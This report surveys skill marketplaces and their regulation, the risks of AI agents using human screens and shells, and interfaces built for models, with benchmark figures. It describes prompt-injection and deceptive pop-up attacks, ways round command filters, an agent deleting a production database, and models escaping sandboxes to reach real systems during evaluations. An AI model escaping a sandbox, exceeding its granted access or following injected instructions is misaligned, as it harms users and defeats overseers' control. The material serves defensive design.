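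A "verified" label can also make people less careful. Kotzias and colleagues point out that Google Play's reputation gives the makers of unwanted apps a strong reason to get listed there. If, hypothetically, the label led people to install three times as many unfamiliar skills, review would have to remove more than two-thirds of the malicious ones before users were any safer than with no review or label. A marketplace could measure the real effect by showing the label to only some users.

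### The owner's power over rivals

A company may sell the model, make the harness, publish its own skills and run the marketplace. It can then refuse a competitor's skill on security grounds, or rank its own first, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the reason is genuine. The market for agents is already concentrated. In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, the French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at over 84% of the global market in May 2026. It describes some agents as becoming "fully-fledged platforms" through which people reach other companies' services.

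The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the core antitrust issues here "are not new", and regulators have dealt with them in app stores. After the UK's competition authority intervened, Apple and Google agreed in February 2026 not to favor their own apps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Apple agree to app store changes* (2026).

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to large companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must let people install rival app stores on its operating system and let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. It must also give developers fair access to its own store, and it may not favor its own products in rankings. The law still allows security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

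Enforcement against Apple has taken years. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) reports that the Commission designated Apple under the Act in September 2023. In January 2024 Apple announced that it would allow rival stores but introduced a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers direct customers to offers elsewhere. On 1 October 2026 Apple replaced the installation fee with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside the App Store. A similar fee per installation would especially burden authors who give popular skills away.

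European regulators have begun to apply competition rules to agents. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) gives June 2027 as the deadline. Schwarzenbach's *Apples Schicksal* (2026) reports that the features include voice activation and running tasks in the background, and that Google has criticized the decision. The Commission has also imposed interim measures on Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp.

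Those cases concern agents' access to users rather than skills' access to agents. No regulator appears to have applied app-store rules to a marketplace for skills or plugins. The closest proposal is in the Autorité de la concurrence's press release *AI agents*. The French regulator recommends that the Commission consider bringing marketplaces for AI models under the DMA. It wants developers to have guaranteed access to any designated marketplace and fair visibility there. Its opinion is only advisory, and the proposal covers marketplaces for models rather than skills.

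### One gatekeeper or several catalogs

Apple argues for a strong gatekeeper, presenting the App Store as a trusted place where review protects users and honest developers. It reports that in one month it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its store and the alternative stores it approves. Apple has a financial interest in arguing for strong gatekeeping because it earns commission on sales.

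Supporters of user choice include Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser competition on iPhones. Its *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority*, from 27 November 2026, reports that the Commission is in talks to make sure rivals can compete with Apple's browser. Paulo Trezentos, who also has a business interest because he runs the alternative app store Aptoide, welcomed the end of Apple's installation fee as a step toward fairer competition. For skills, the argument would be that a developer rejected by one company should have another way to reach users.

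The evidence on competing stores is mixed. Amazon's low rate of unwanted apps shows that a rival store can be careful, while Huawei's high rate shows that more choice can also bring more risk. The malicious Edge extensions show that one store's findings don't automatically reach another. Competing skill catalogs would be much safer if they shared their malware findings and promptly investigated matching listings.

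Store owners can also separate the malware check from the decision about what to list. Apple requires apps from outside its store to pass a review called Notarization, and Google's built-in scanner, Play Protect, checks Android apps from any source. A harness could similarly block known malicious skills from every catalog and let users or administrators decide which catalogs to trust. The company that makes the harness could use the check to delay or block a rival's skill, so the check would need narrow published criteria, a deadline and an independent appeal. It would miss new attacks and careless design, so people who want more protection could choose a stricter catalog.

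## What goes wrong when a model uses tools built for people

Designers of graphical programs assume that the user can see the screen, notice when it changes and has some sense of what is normal. Someone about to click "Continue" will usually stop if an advertisement slides over the button, and may wonder why a news site wants to install something. A command line gives its user less help, because the shell, the program that runs typed commands, doesn't check whether the user meant them. For example, `rm *.tmp` deletes the temporary files in a folder, but `rm * .tmp`, with one extra space, deletes every ordinary file there, usually without asking.

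### Misread screens

To press a button, a model has to decide which button to press and then find it in the screenshot. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) calls the second step visual grounding. In the paper's example, a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The agent might wrongly decide to change the Title field, or it might choose Description but click on Title. In the second case, the agent's stated plan looks right, so a reviewer who reads only the plan would miss the error.

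Models can click well off target even when nothing interferes. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, had three models click a "Place Order" button. Claude Opus 4.6 located it correctly, GPT-4o aimed about 50 pixels lower, and Qwen3.6-plus aimed so low that it would probably have missed the button. Newer models may well be more accurate.

Even an accurate click is hard to control. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) points out that the same `click(x, y)` call could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position.

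### Instructions and lures on the screen

Anthropic notes that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script a browser agent loads could carry hostile instructions. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this on phones by placing instructions in content that an app's other users could have posted. It covered five agents, ten apps and eleven attack goals, and every agent was vulnerable. The realism of the altered screen did not predict whether an attack succeeded, so filtering out crude fakes would not be enough. The researchers didn't measure how the agents performed without an attack, so some failures may have been ordinary misreadings.

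Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested attacks that contain no suspicious instruction. They built 360 pages from screenshots of ten real websites and added a pop-up with an ordinary request, such as to sign in again because the session had expired. The button led to a file download, a sign-in form or a permission page that the attacker controlled, but the screenshot did not show the destination. A model playing the attacker could revise each page's pop-up over up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defense it was trying to beat.

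The agent completed the harmful action in about 92% of cases on average, both across 10 defenses tested on agents that see only screenshots and across 11 defenses tested on agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

This is close to a worst case. The attacker knew how each defense worked and could practice against it, and an attack counted as successful if the agent typed any text into the fake sign-in form. People fall for pop-ups like these too. But the result shows that inspecting the screen helps little when the danger is in the link. Restricting the agent's browser to approved sites would stop many of these attacks, however convincing the pop-up, but it isn't practical for open-ended web research.

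### A screen that changes before the click

Web pages often change while the model is deciding what to do. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click. If the agent chose its click before the advertisement appeared, it opens the advertisement. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program acts on a state that has changed since it checked. In ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Xu measured an average delay of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click, with a range of about 3 to 13 seconds.

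Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites. All ten failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that click at screen coordinates did badly when the layout shifted. Agents that select a page element by its identifier often avoided this problem, because the action usually just fails if the element is gone.

Neither method helps when the layout stays the same but the information changes. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model is working. The buy button is still in the same place, so the agent clicks it and buys the ticket for $700.

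The remedy is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues wrote software that records changes to the page while the model works. If the software finds any, it cancels the click and tells the user. This cuts the gap to roughly a tenth of a second, though a page that changes constantly could interrupt the agent often.

Xu's version compares screenshots and open windows. It caught all 180 attempts to put another window on the screen before the click, with no false alarms, but missed almost all attempts to change a web page invisibly. A desktop agent therefore needs to monitor both the screen and the page's underlying structure. Xu's attacker already had a program running in the user's session and could have done plenty of harm without the agent, so pages that change on their own are probably the more common problem.

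### Why a command is hard to judge

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "delete all .tmp files in the project directory". Whether it is safe depends on how the user's project works, which can't be determined from the instruction alone. A command's effect can also depend on the current folder, which files match a pattern, and values that the shell fills in only when it runs the command.

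Shells also let users combine commands, so that one uses another's output. Reading a file and sending text to a website may each be harmless, but together they can send a private file to a stranger.

A capable model is good at finding such combinations. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code to find out why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in a program. He left for a few minutes and came back to see the agent opening browser windows and navigating to the faulty dialog. He had given it no browser tool and had been fairly sure it could not control a browser. The agent had worked out how to do so with ordinary shell commands. It did no harm, but an administrator who judged its abilities from its list of tools would have underestimated them.

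For the same reason, a list of permitted command names is a weak control. A rule that allows `python` allows any program written in Python. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them or start another program. Removing such commands makes the agent much less useful, especially for programming.

A filter that reads the whole command works better, but it has to interpret the text exactly as the shell will. Gong and colleagues add that filters typically allow or refuse an operation in all circumstances, but deleting a file is risky only if the user didn't ask for it. Blocking a command may not prevent its effect. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents could get around a restriction on commands by using other permitted tools.

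### Attack rates on screens and command lines

In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in which an attacker hid instructions in material the agent would read. The safeguards in the last column are filters that look for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attempts | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
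|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Graphical control of a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

A coding agent works mostly through files and a command line, but these figures don't establish that command lines are much more dangerous than screens. The attackers differed between settings, and Fable 5.1 did not answer all the requests. In the test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity topics sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

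On a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, the order was reversed. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success when the model used a graphical interface and a 0.3% chance when it was coding.

Resistance to injected instructions on screens has improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Zhang and colleagues' much higher rate is consistent with this improvement because their attackers tailored each pop-up to the defense, while Anthropic's browser test reused attacks devised against an older model. A model may also learn to ignore hidden commands but still click a button that seems to be part of the website.

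### How a development task destroyed live data

The damage an error can do depends on what the agent can reach. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that offers online programming tools, was supposed to be doing development work but deleted a production database, which holds a service's live data. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to an overly broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources.

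The agent caused this damage without an attacker because it had ambient authority over data the task did not require. If it had been able to change only a test copy, the same mistake might have taken someone a few minutes to fix by restoring the copy.

Better models reduce the number of errors but not the damage each one can do. Suppose an agent runs 50,000 commands a year and one in 10,000 deletes something it shouldn't. A better model might cut those five errors to one, but if the agent still has access to the live database, that one error could destroy it.

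### The case for keeping human tools

The main reason to keep tools built for people is that they work with nearly all software. Without them, a company that depends on a twenty-year-old accounting system might have to wait for someone to build a new interface for it.

People can also watch an agent use a screen. Willison discovered what his agent was doing because browser windows opened in front of him, whereas an API call might have left only a line in a log. But this works only while someone is watching, and Willison missed the first few minutes.

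Existing permissions also still apply. If an accounts clerk's login can view invoices but not delete them, an agent using that login has the same limits. A new interface needs its own permission checks, which its developers may get wrong. The drawback of using a person's login is that most people's accounts carry ambient authority, so the agent can use any of the account's permissions, even ones its task doesn't require.

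Models know shells well, presumably because their training data include decades of manuals, scripts and user questions. But they have to learn an unfamiliar interface from whatever description the harness puts in the prompt.

### Sandboxes and separate accounts

A container is a common kind of sandbox that gives a program its own files and network rules. For the invoice task, the harness could run the agent's commands in a container that holds only the Downloads and Invoices folders and has no internet connection. Nobody would then have to judge every command. The agent could still delete the invoices by mistake, so the user would need a backup.

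Products vary a lot in how much they isolate their coding agents. Wang and colleagues contrast Codex, which they describe as running in a container without network access, with Aider, which has no sandbox. They call Codex's approach safe but obstructive, since many legitimate programming tasks require downloads.

A sandbox also has to be outside the agent's control. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one designed for security and one that runs an existing agent inside a protective wrapper. In all four, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the part that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that part might be able to disable the checks. Operating systems avoid this by running such checks at a higher level of privilege. Pirch and colleagues concluded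 that using these agents securely takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge, which most people who install a personal assistant won't have.

A separate account for the agent is often simpler. An administrator gives the agent its own login with access only to what its work requires. This also makes the agent's actions easy to tell apart from the user's in the records. In the Replit case, an account with no rights to the production database would have prevented the loss. The drawback is that somebody has to add and remove access as the agent's tasks change.

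Very capable models sometimes get out of a sandbox. Anthropic says an outside tester saw isolated cases of Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes more serious cases, in which Claude models reached the internet during tests in another company's environment and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. OpenAI disclosed in the same month that several of its models had escaped an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

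All three organizations' systems and OpenAI's test environment were exposed during cybersecurity evaluations, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would try to escape. They are still a good reason to keep valuable passwords out of the sandbox.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed as of April 2026 ask users to approve individual actions. They note that one request to reorganize a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic has observed approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows repeated prompts, among Claude Code's users.

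Choosing "always allow" stops the approval prompts but leaves the permission in place for later actions, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow it again. An approval can also go out of date because, as Zhu and Wang point out, the file or account a user approved may change before the action takes effect.

Anthropic has since made a different system, auto mode, the default in Claude Code. It combines the two filters from the browser tests of Fable 5.1, in which no attack got past both. Auto mode should catch routine attacks better than a tired user would, but its filters can make mistakes and lack information about the user's plans. Approval prompts are still worthwhile for a few actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse, such as paying an invoice or deleting a year's records.

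### Planning before reading the screen

Two research designs keep the graphical interface but limit how displayed text can affect the agent's decisions. Foerster and colleagues adapted an earlier system called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. A planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program before it receives any screen content. A second model looks at the screen and supplies the information the program needs, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is showing. Instructions hidden on the screen can mislead the second model, but they can't add a step to the program.

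The planner has to anticipate whatever might appear, so its programs are long, averaging 213 lines and about 40 branches. Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, but that figure allows five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without the protection, the protected agent solved 62 within five attempts and only 31 on the first.

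An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site while still following its plan. A later study, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), also found that trusted planning alone does not prevent branch steering.

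Secure-CUA plans one step at a time. In the example of the shop owner, it works as follows:

1. Software covers the review and any advertisements with labeled blanks.
2. A model that sees only the covered page writes a short program, which gets the text of the review and types it into the Description field.
3. A separate model reads the review and returns the text, which the program can insert but never treats as an instruction.
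4. Another model finds the Description field on the covered page, so nothing in the review or an advertisement can redirect the click.

The CaMeL design lacks the last protection. When Choudhary and colleagues attacked it with misleading content on a discussion site, it downvoted one post instead of upvoting another in four of five runs.

With no attacker present, Secure-CUA succeeded on 53.55% of runs across 400 website tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the CaMeL design. It took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. Its difference in success rate from the unprotected agent varied by model and website. Secure-CUA's rate was 20 points higher in one combination and 13 points lower in another.

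The proof behind the security claim assumes that the software has correctly labeled everything an attacker could control. The proof also doesn't guarantee that answers from the covered content are correct, so an agent could still make a bad purchase because of a false review. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labeling rules by hand and suggest that other researchers' techniques could automate the work. Until then, someone has to work out which parts of each application outsiders can fill in, and update the rules when the design changes. A developer who knows an application that well has already done some of the work of building an interface for models.

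## Interfaces built for models: how they work and how well

A developer who builds a dedicated interface decides which operations the work requires and offers the model only those. The model no longer has to find a button or write a shell command. In tests so far, agents' performance with such interfaces has depended mostly on how many of the necessary operations the developer included.

### The parts of an operation

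Each operation in a dedicated interface has a name, inputs with stated types, a description of its effect, a structured result, and errors that the model can act on. Here is how a developer might define `file_invoice`, the operation from the earlier example, for an MCP server:

```
{
  "name": "file_invoice",
  "description": "Moves one PDF from Downloads to the Invoices folder for its month. Never overwrites a file.",
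  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file":  {"type": "string"},
      "month": {"type": "string",
                "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])$"}
    },
    "required": ["file", "month"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"new_path": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false}
}
```

The pattern for `month` accepts `2026-11` but not "November", so the server can reject a badly formed call before it moves anything. The output field gives the file's new location, so the model doesn't have to list the folder to check. The last line labels the operation as one that changes something, but the harness has to rely on the developer to label it correctly.

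The definition has no field for errors. Instead, the server returns a result marked as an error, ideally with a message the model can act on, such as "2026-11 already contains scan-014.pdf". If the message is only "failed", the model may repeat the same call.

A local interface can work directly with files and applications on the user's computer, while a remote one acts on data an outside service holds. `file_invoice` has to be local because the invoices are in the user's Downloads folder.

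Interfaces built for models became well known through SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent whose creators called its command set an "agent-computer interface". The model got simple commands for searching a project, viewing a limited part of a file and making edits, instead of a bare shell. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) credits purpose-built interfaces like this one with substantially better results than generic alternatives.

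### DMI: naming the result instead of the clicks

Most desktop applications have no interface for models, and their makers may never build one. *From Imperative to Declarative* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a way to add one from outside. With its Declarative Model Interface (DMI), a model specifies the intended result and ordinary software does the clicking.

For example, to give every slide in a PowerPoint presentation a blue background, an agent using the screen has to click Design, Format Background, Solid fill, Fill Color, Blue and then Apply to All. With DMI, the model names only "Blue" and "Apply to All".

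This takes some preparation for each application:

1. A program clicks through the application and records which buttons and menus each click reveals. It reads them through Windows' accessibility features, which also let screen readers describe programs to blind users.
2. The program turns this record into a map in which every button has exactly one route. The same blue square may color the text, its outline or its underline, depending on the menu that led there. Copying every shared menu for every route would make the map enormous, so the program copies small menus and stores large ones once, with a reference number for each way in.
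3. The program writes the map out as text, at about 15 tokens per button or menu. Word, Excel and PowerPoint each have more than 4,000 of these, so the model starts with a core of 1,000 to 2,000 and can ask for the rest.

The model then calls the `visit` operation with a list of commands. Each command gives the target's number in `id` and can include `text` to type something or `entry_ref_id` to specify the route into a shared menu. DMI works out the path from the current screen, makes the clicks, and reports problems such as a disabled button. Other operations set a scrollbar to a percentage, select lines of text, or return the full contents of a cell.

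If an unrelated window is in the way, DMI closes it, choosing "OK" over "Cancel" so that changes are saved. This could confirm a change that the model did not request.

Wang and colleagues tested DMI on 27 Office tasks, running each three times. Microsoft's UFO-2 agent, using GPT-5 and limited to the screen, succeeded in 36 of the 81 runs (44.4%). With DMI added, it succeeded in 60 (74.1%). On the tasks that every method solved, the average number of model calls fell from 7.94 to 4.60.

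With GPT-5, the map alone did not help, and the success rate was 42.0% when the agent received it but still had to click for itself. The benefit for GPT-5 therefore came from handing over the clicking, though a smaller model gained a little from the map. Of the 21 runs that failed with DMI, 17 failed because the task was ambiguous or the model misunderstood the task or what a button did.

The test was small, with only 27 tasks, all in Office. Wang and colleagues turned off UFO-2's access to Office's programming interface because most applications lack one, so DMI was compared only with clicking. Mapping each application took up to three hours of automatic exploration and about a day and a half of a person's time, and each map fits only one version of the application. DMI can't help with freehand drawing, and web pages change too often to map. The agent goes back to the mouse for anything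 DMI doesn't cover.

### ANIS: commands generated from the installed application

In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) first studied what makes software easy for an agent to use. They had agents running on two models attempt the same tasks with four releases of each of six desktop applications. The agents used each application's software development kit (SDK), which lets programmers control the application with code. Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. In QGIS, a mapping program, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%.

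One QGIS task was to color a map of countries by GDP in bands of equal width. In the old release, the agent had to construct eleven bands itself, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release had a single operation for this, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

Wu and colleagues concluded that agents need operations that are easy to find, that match what users want to do, and that come with a way to check the result. The old releases only suggested these principles. ANIS, the system they built next, generates its commands from the application installed on the computer:

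1. ANIS asks the running application for its operations, objects and menu items.
2. A language model writes a command for each useful one, and ANIS tries it out. It keeps a command only if the effect is still there after it saves and reopens the file.
3. Where possible, ANIS pairs each command that changes a property with one that reads it. It groups commands by the object they affect, so an agent can browse short summaries before it loads any details.
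4. As agents use the commands, ANIS looks for sequences that recur in at least three requests. If a sequence serves a common goal, ANIS packages it as one command and tests it on a clean file. Five steps for making a printable QGIS map with a legend, scale bar and title became one command in this way.

The researchers tested ANIS on 368 tasks in eight applications. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

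| Interface | Success with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Success with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application's SDK | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything, an earlier command generator | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single-step commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with packaged commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

The reduction in token use is much more impressive than the gain in success. The packaged commands came partly from the same tasks used to test them. In a fairer test on 110 separate tasks, they raised the number solved from 64 to 67, which could easily be chance.

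The commands for checking results were more valuable. When the researchers told agents not to use them, their success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. In one run without them, an agent had to turn a chair to face a table in the 3D program Blender. It rotated the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had worked, but the chair still faced the wrong way.

ANIS did worse than the SDK in Blender and in FreeCAD, an engineering design program. In FreeCAD, DeepSeek's success rate was 96.8% with the SDK and 77.4% with ANIS. Many operations in these programs work only after other objects have been set up correctly, and ANIS discarded some of these operations because it could not reproduce the required setup. The commands need to be generated only once per application, which took 17 to 36 hours.

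### The forms already in use

Local MCP servers are the most common dedicated interfaces for coding agents, and Claude Code and Codex both support them.

WebMCP applies the same idea to web pages. The page's developer registers operations with the browser, and an agent can call them instead of finding and clicking buttons. A shop might offer one operation to search its products and another to add a product to the basket. Engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed WebMCP as a web standard, and Google opened an early preview in Chrome in February 2026.

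Phone operating systems have similar interfaces. Apple introduced App Intents in 2022, before today's agents existed, so that developers could declare an app's actions and inputs for Siri, Spotlight search and the Shortcuts automation app. Android's AppFunctions, which arrived with Android 16 in 2025, lets an app offer functions to assistants that have permission to call them.

WebMCP, App Intents and AppFunctions depend on each developer to add operations, unlike DMI and ANIS, which work on existing software. A company with a website and two phone apps may have to describe the same operation three times. It will probably start with the few actions that most customers use, so agents will still have to use the screen for the rest.

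### Screens and commands on the same tasks

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of the two approaches. It tested two groups of agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, and each task had the same goal, starting point and final check for both groups. One group could use only the screen, while the other had to make changes through commands that CLI-Anything had generated for each application. The paper calls this a command line, but it is closer to a dedicated interface than to an open shell, because the agents could not write a program to edit the files.

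| Model | Success with the screen | Success with commands | Average time, screen | Average time, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 188 s |

The paper's main comparison is between the best agent of each kind, at 59.1% and 48.2%, but those agents used different models. With the same model, agents using the screen succeeded about twice as often as agents using commands, although the commands were faster.

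The results varied a lot by type of work. Commands worked better for drawing a four-page diagram with named shapes and connectors, because an agent could create each part directly, while agents using the screen ran out of steps. Agents using the screen did better at adding chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity, because the commands could not reliably create the labels.

On 343 tasks, *OpenComputer* (2026) also found that screen agents passed more often, while a command-line agent that could write scripts as well worked faster. This only partly confirms the earlier finding, because Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from the same collection.

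Business software gave a different ranking. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, which companies use for IT support, software projects and business records. One agent called ready-made operations from MCP servers, another used a web browser, and the third wrote code in a terminal that called each platform's programming interface directly. These are their success rates and average costs per task:

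| Model | MCP operations | Web browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Failures raise the MCP agent's cost per completed task. For Sonnet 4.6, dividing cost by success rate gives about $1.55 per completed task with MCP operations, $4.56 with the browser and $0.77 with the terminal. The researchers work for ServiceNow, whose platform was one of the three tested, but the terminal agent also did well on the other two. The terminal agent needs a good programming interface to call, which these platforms have and many older programs lack.

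### How much of the gap is missing operations

In both studies, the agents with ready-made operations failed mainly because they lacked the operation they needed. Bechard and colleagues describe an agent that had to order an iPad through ServiceNow. It found the iPad in the catalog, but none of its 83 operations could place an order, so it created a support ticket instead.

Zhou and colleagues found that the original commands could reliably meet only 37.6% of the conditions tested in the final checks. After they had a model fix the gaps, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. That was ten points above the best screen agent, and GPT-5.5 took about a third as long.

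The repairs used information from the final checks, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer would achieve without knowing the tasks in advance. Even with that information, the repaired commands did not help with web tasks, and success on documents and spreadsheets fell.

Bechard and colleagues reasonably conclude that a few general operations can be better than many narrow ones. Success rates were 11.5% to 18.5% with ServiceNow's 83 MCP operations and more than 55% with ERPNext's seven, which could create, read, change or delete any type of record. General operations are weaker security controls, though, because an operation that can change any record restricts an agent much less than one that can only file an invoice.

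### When both interfaces can do the same things

To separate the effect of an interface from the effect of its coverage, researchers have to compare interfaces that offer the same abilities. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) did this in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, using three simulated environments, for household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They offered each operation as either an MCP tool or a typed command, and the same software carried it out in both cases.

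Neither format was better overall. Across six models and three environments, MCP scored higher in 8 of the 18 comparisons and commands in 10. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands on the household tasks, but did better with MCP on the shopping tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the strongest model in the study, the two formats were never more than four points apart.

Part of the difference came from calls that the model worded incorrectly. When Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an action first, then correct only the format if the call failed, its scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points. Developers who use smaller models should therefore test both formats, but with a strong model the choice may hardly affect success.

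Programming tasks gave a similar result. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools for fixing bugs, all with roughly the same abilities as a plain shell. Each of three models tried 65 problems ten times with each set. Success rates were similar, but simple structured tools for searching, viewing and editing made success more consistent from one attempt to the next. The improvement was largest for the weakest model and small for the other two.

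The harness can matter more than either format. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested seven harnesses on one GitHub task, which included changing a file and proposing the change to the project. Typical usage ranged from about 14,700 input tokens to 289,000, depending on the harness.

In 13 cases, the same harness and model completed the task both with GitHub's MCP server and with its command-line program. The MCP server used from 0.43 to 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line program, with a median of 0.93. Most of these configurations ran only once, and repeating an identical run typically changed the count by a factor of 1.5, so the study can't establish which interface uses fewer input tokens.

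### Typed tools or command lines

Developers who prefer command lines argue that models have already been trained on them. Alier Forment and colleagues report that Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, also argues that tool definitions are newer and rarer in the training data, and that a model can learn an unfamiliar command-line program by reading its help text. This is plausible, but Shi and colleagues' mixed results suggest that familiarity is only one factor.

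A more common complaint is that MCP fills up the prompt. Haldar's *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* gives this as one reason for the protocol's bad reputation. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) gives a range of 100 to 55,000 tokens for tool definitions. Many harnesses send the definitions with every request, so 10,000 tokens of definitions add up to 200,000 tokens over a task that needs 20 requests.

Model providers usually charge less for text they have just processed. With a 90% discount on repeats, those 200,000 tokens would cost about as much as 29,000 at full price. The definitions still take up space that the model could use for the task.

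A harness can avoid most of this by loading definitions only when the model asks for them. In the GitHub test, four harnesses sent all 44 of the server's definitions every time, and their completed runs used a median of about 217,000 tokens. A fifth, Hermes, sent seven tool definitions, including one for looking up the others, and used about 71,000. Alier Forment and colleagues caution that Hermes also differs from the others in other ways, so the loading method may not explain the whole difference. But typed tools don't inherently require many tokens, since ANIS offers thousands of commands and still uses few.

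A better argument for command lines is that they let an agent combine operations. An agent totaling 300 invoices may need 300 calls if it has a typed operation that reads one invoice at a time, and every result goes into the prompt. In a shell, it can run a short script that reads them all and returns only the total.

Shell programs usually exchange plain text, so small changes in one program's output can cause mistakes in the next. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* gives the example of a command that starts printing a header line, which makes the next command's count wrong. Typed results avoid this because each value has a label.

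Agents that write code can work efficiently and still be limited to typed operations. In the bug-fixing study, agents that wrote Python instead of making separate tool calls took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens, with similar success. Xu and colleagues let that code work on the files directly, but a harness could instead let it call only typed operations. Anthropic has described a similar design, in which the model writes code that calls MCP tools. This is probably the best design for large jobs, though the harness needs a safe place to run the code.

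The same disagreement comes up over skills. One post is titled "Why aren't Claw skills just MCP server install instructions?" The main reason is that skills and servers do different jobs. A server could supply a `file_invoice` tool, while a skill could include the advice that one supplier prints the due date where others print the invoice date. An author can publish such advice without keeping a server running. A skill containing only server install instructions would also give marketplace reviewers another program to check outside the skill's folder.

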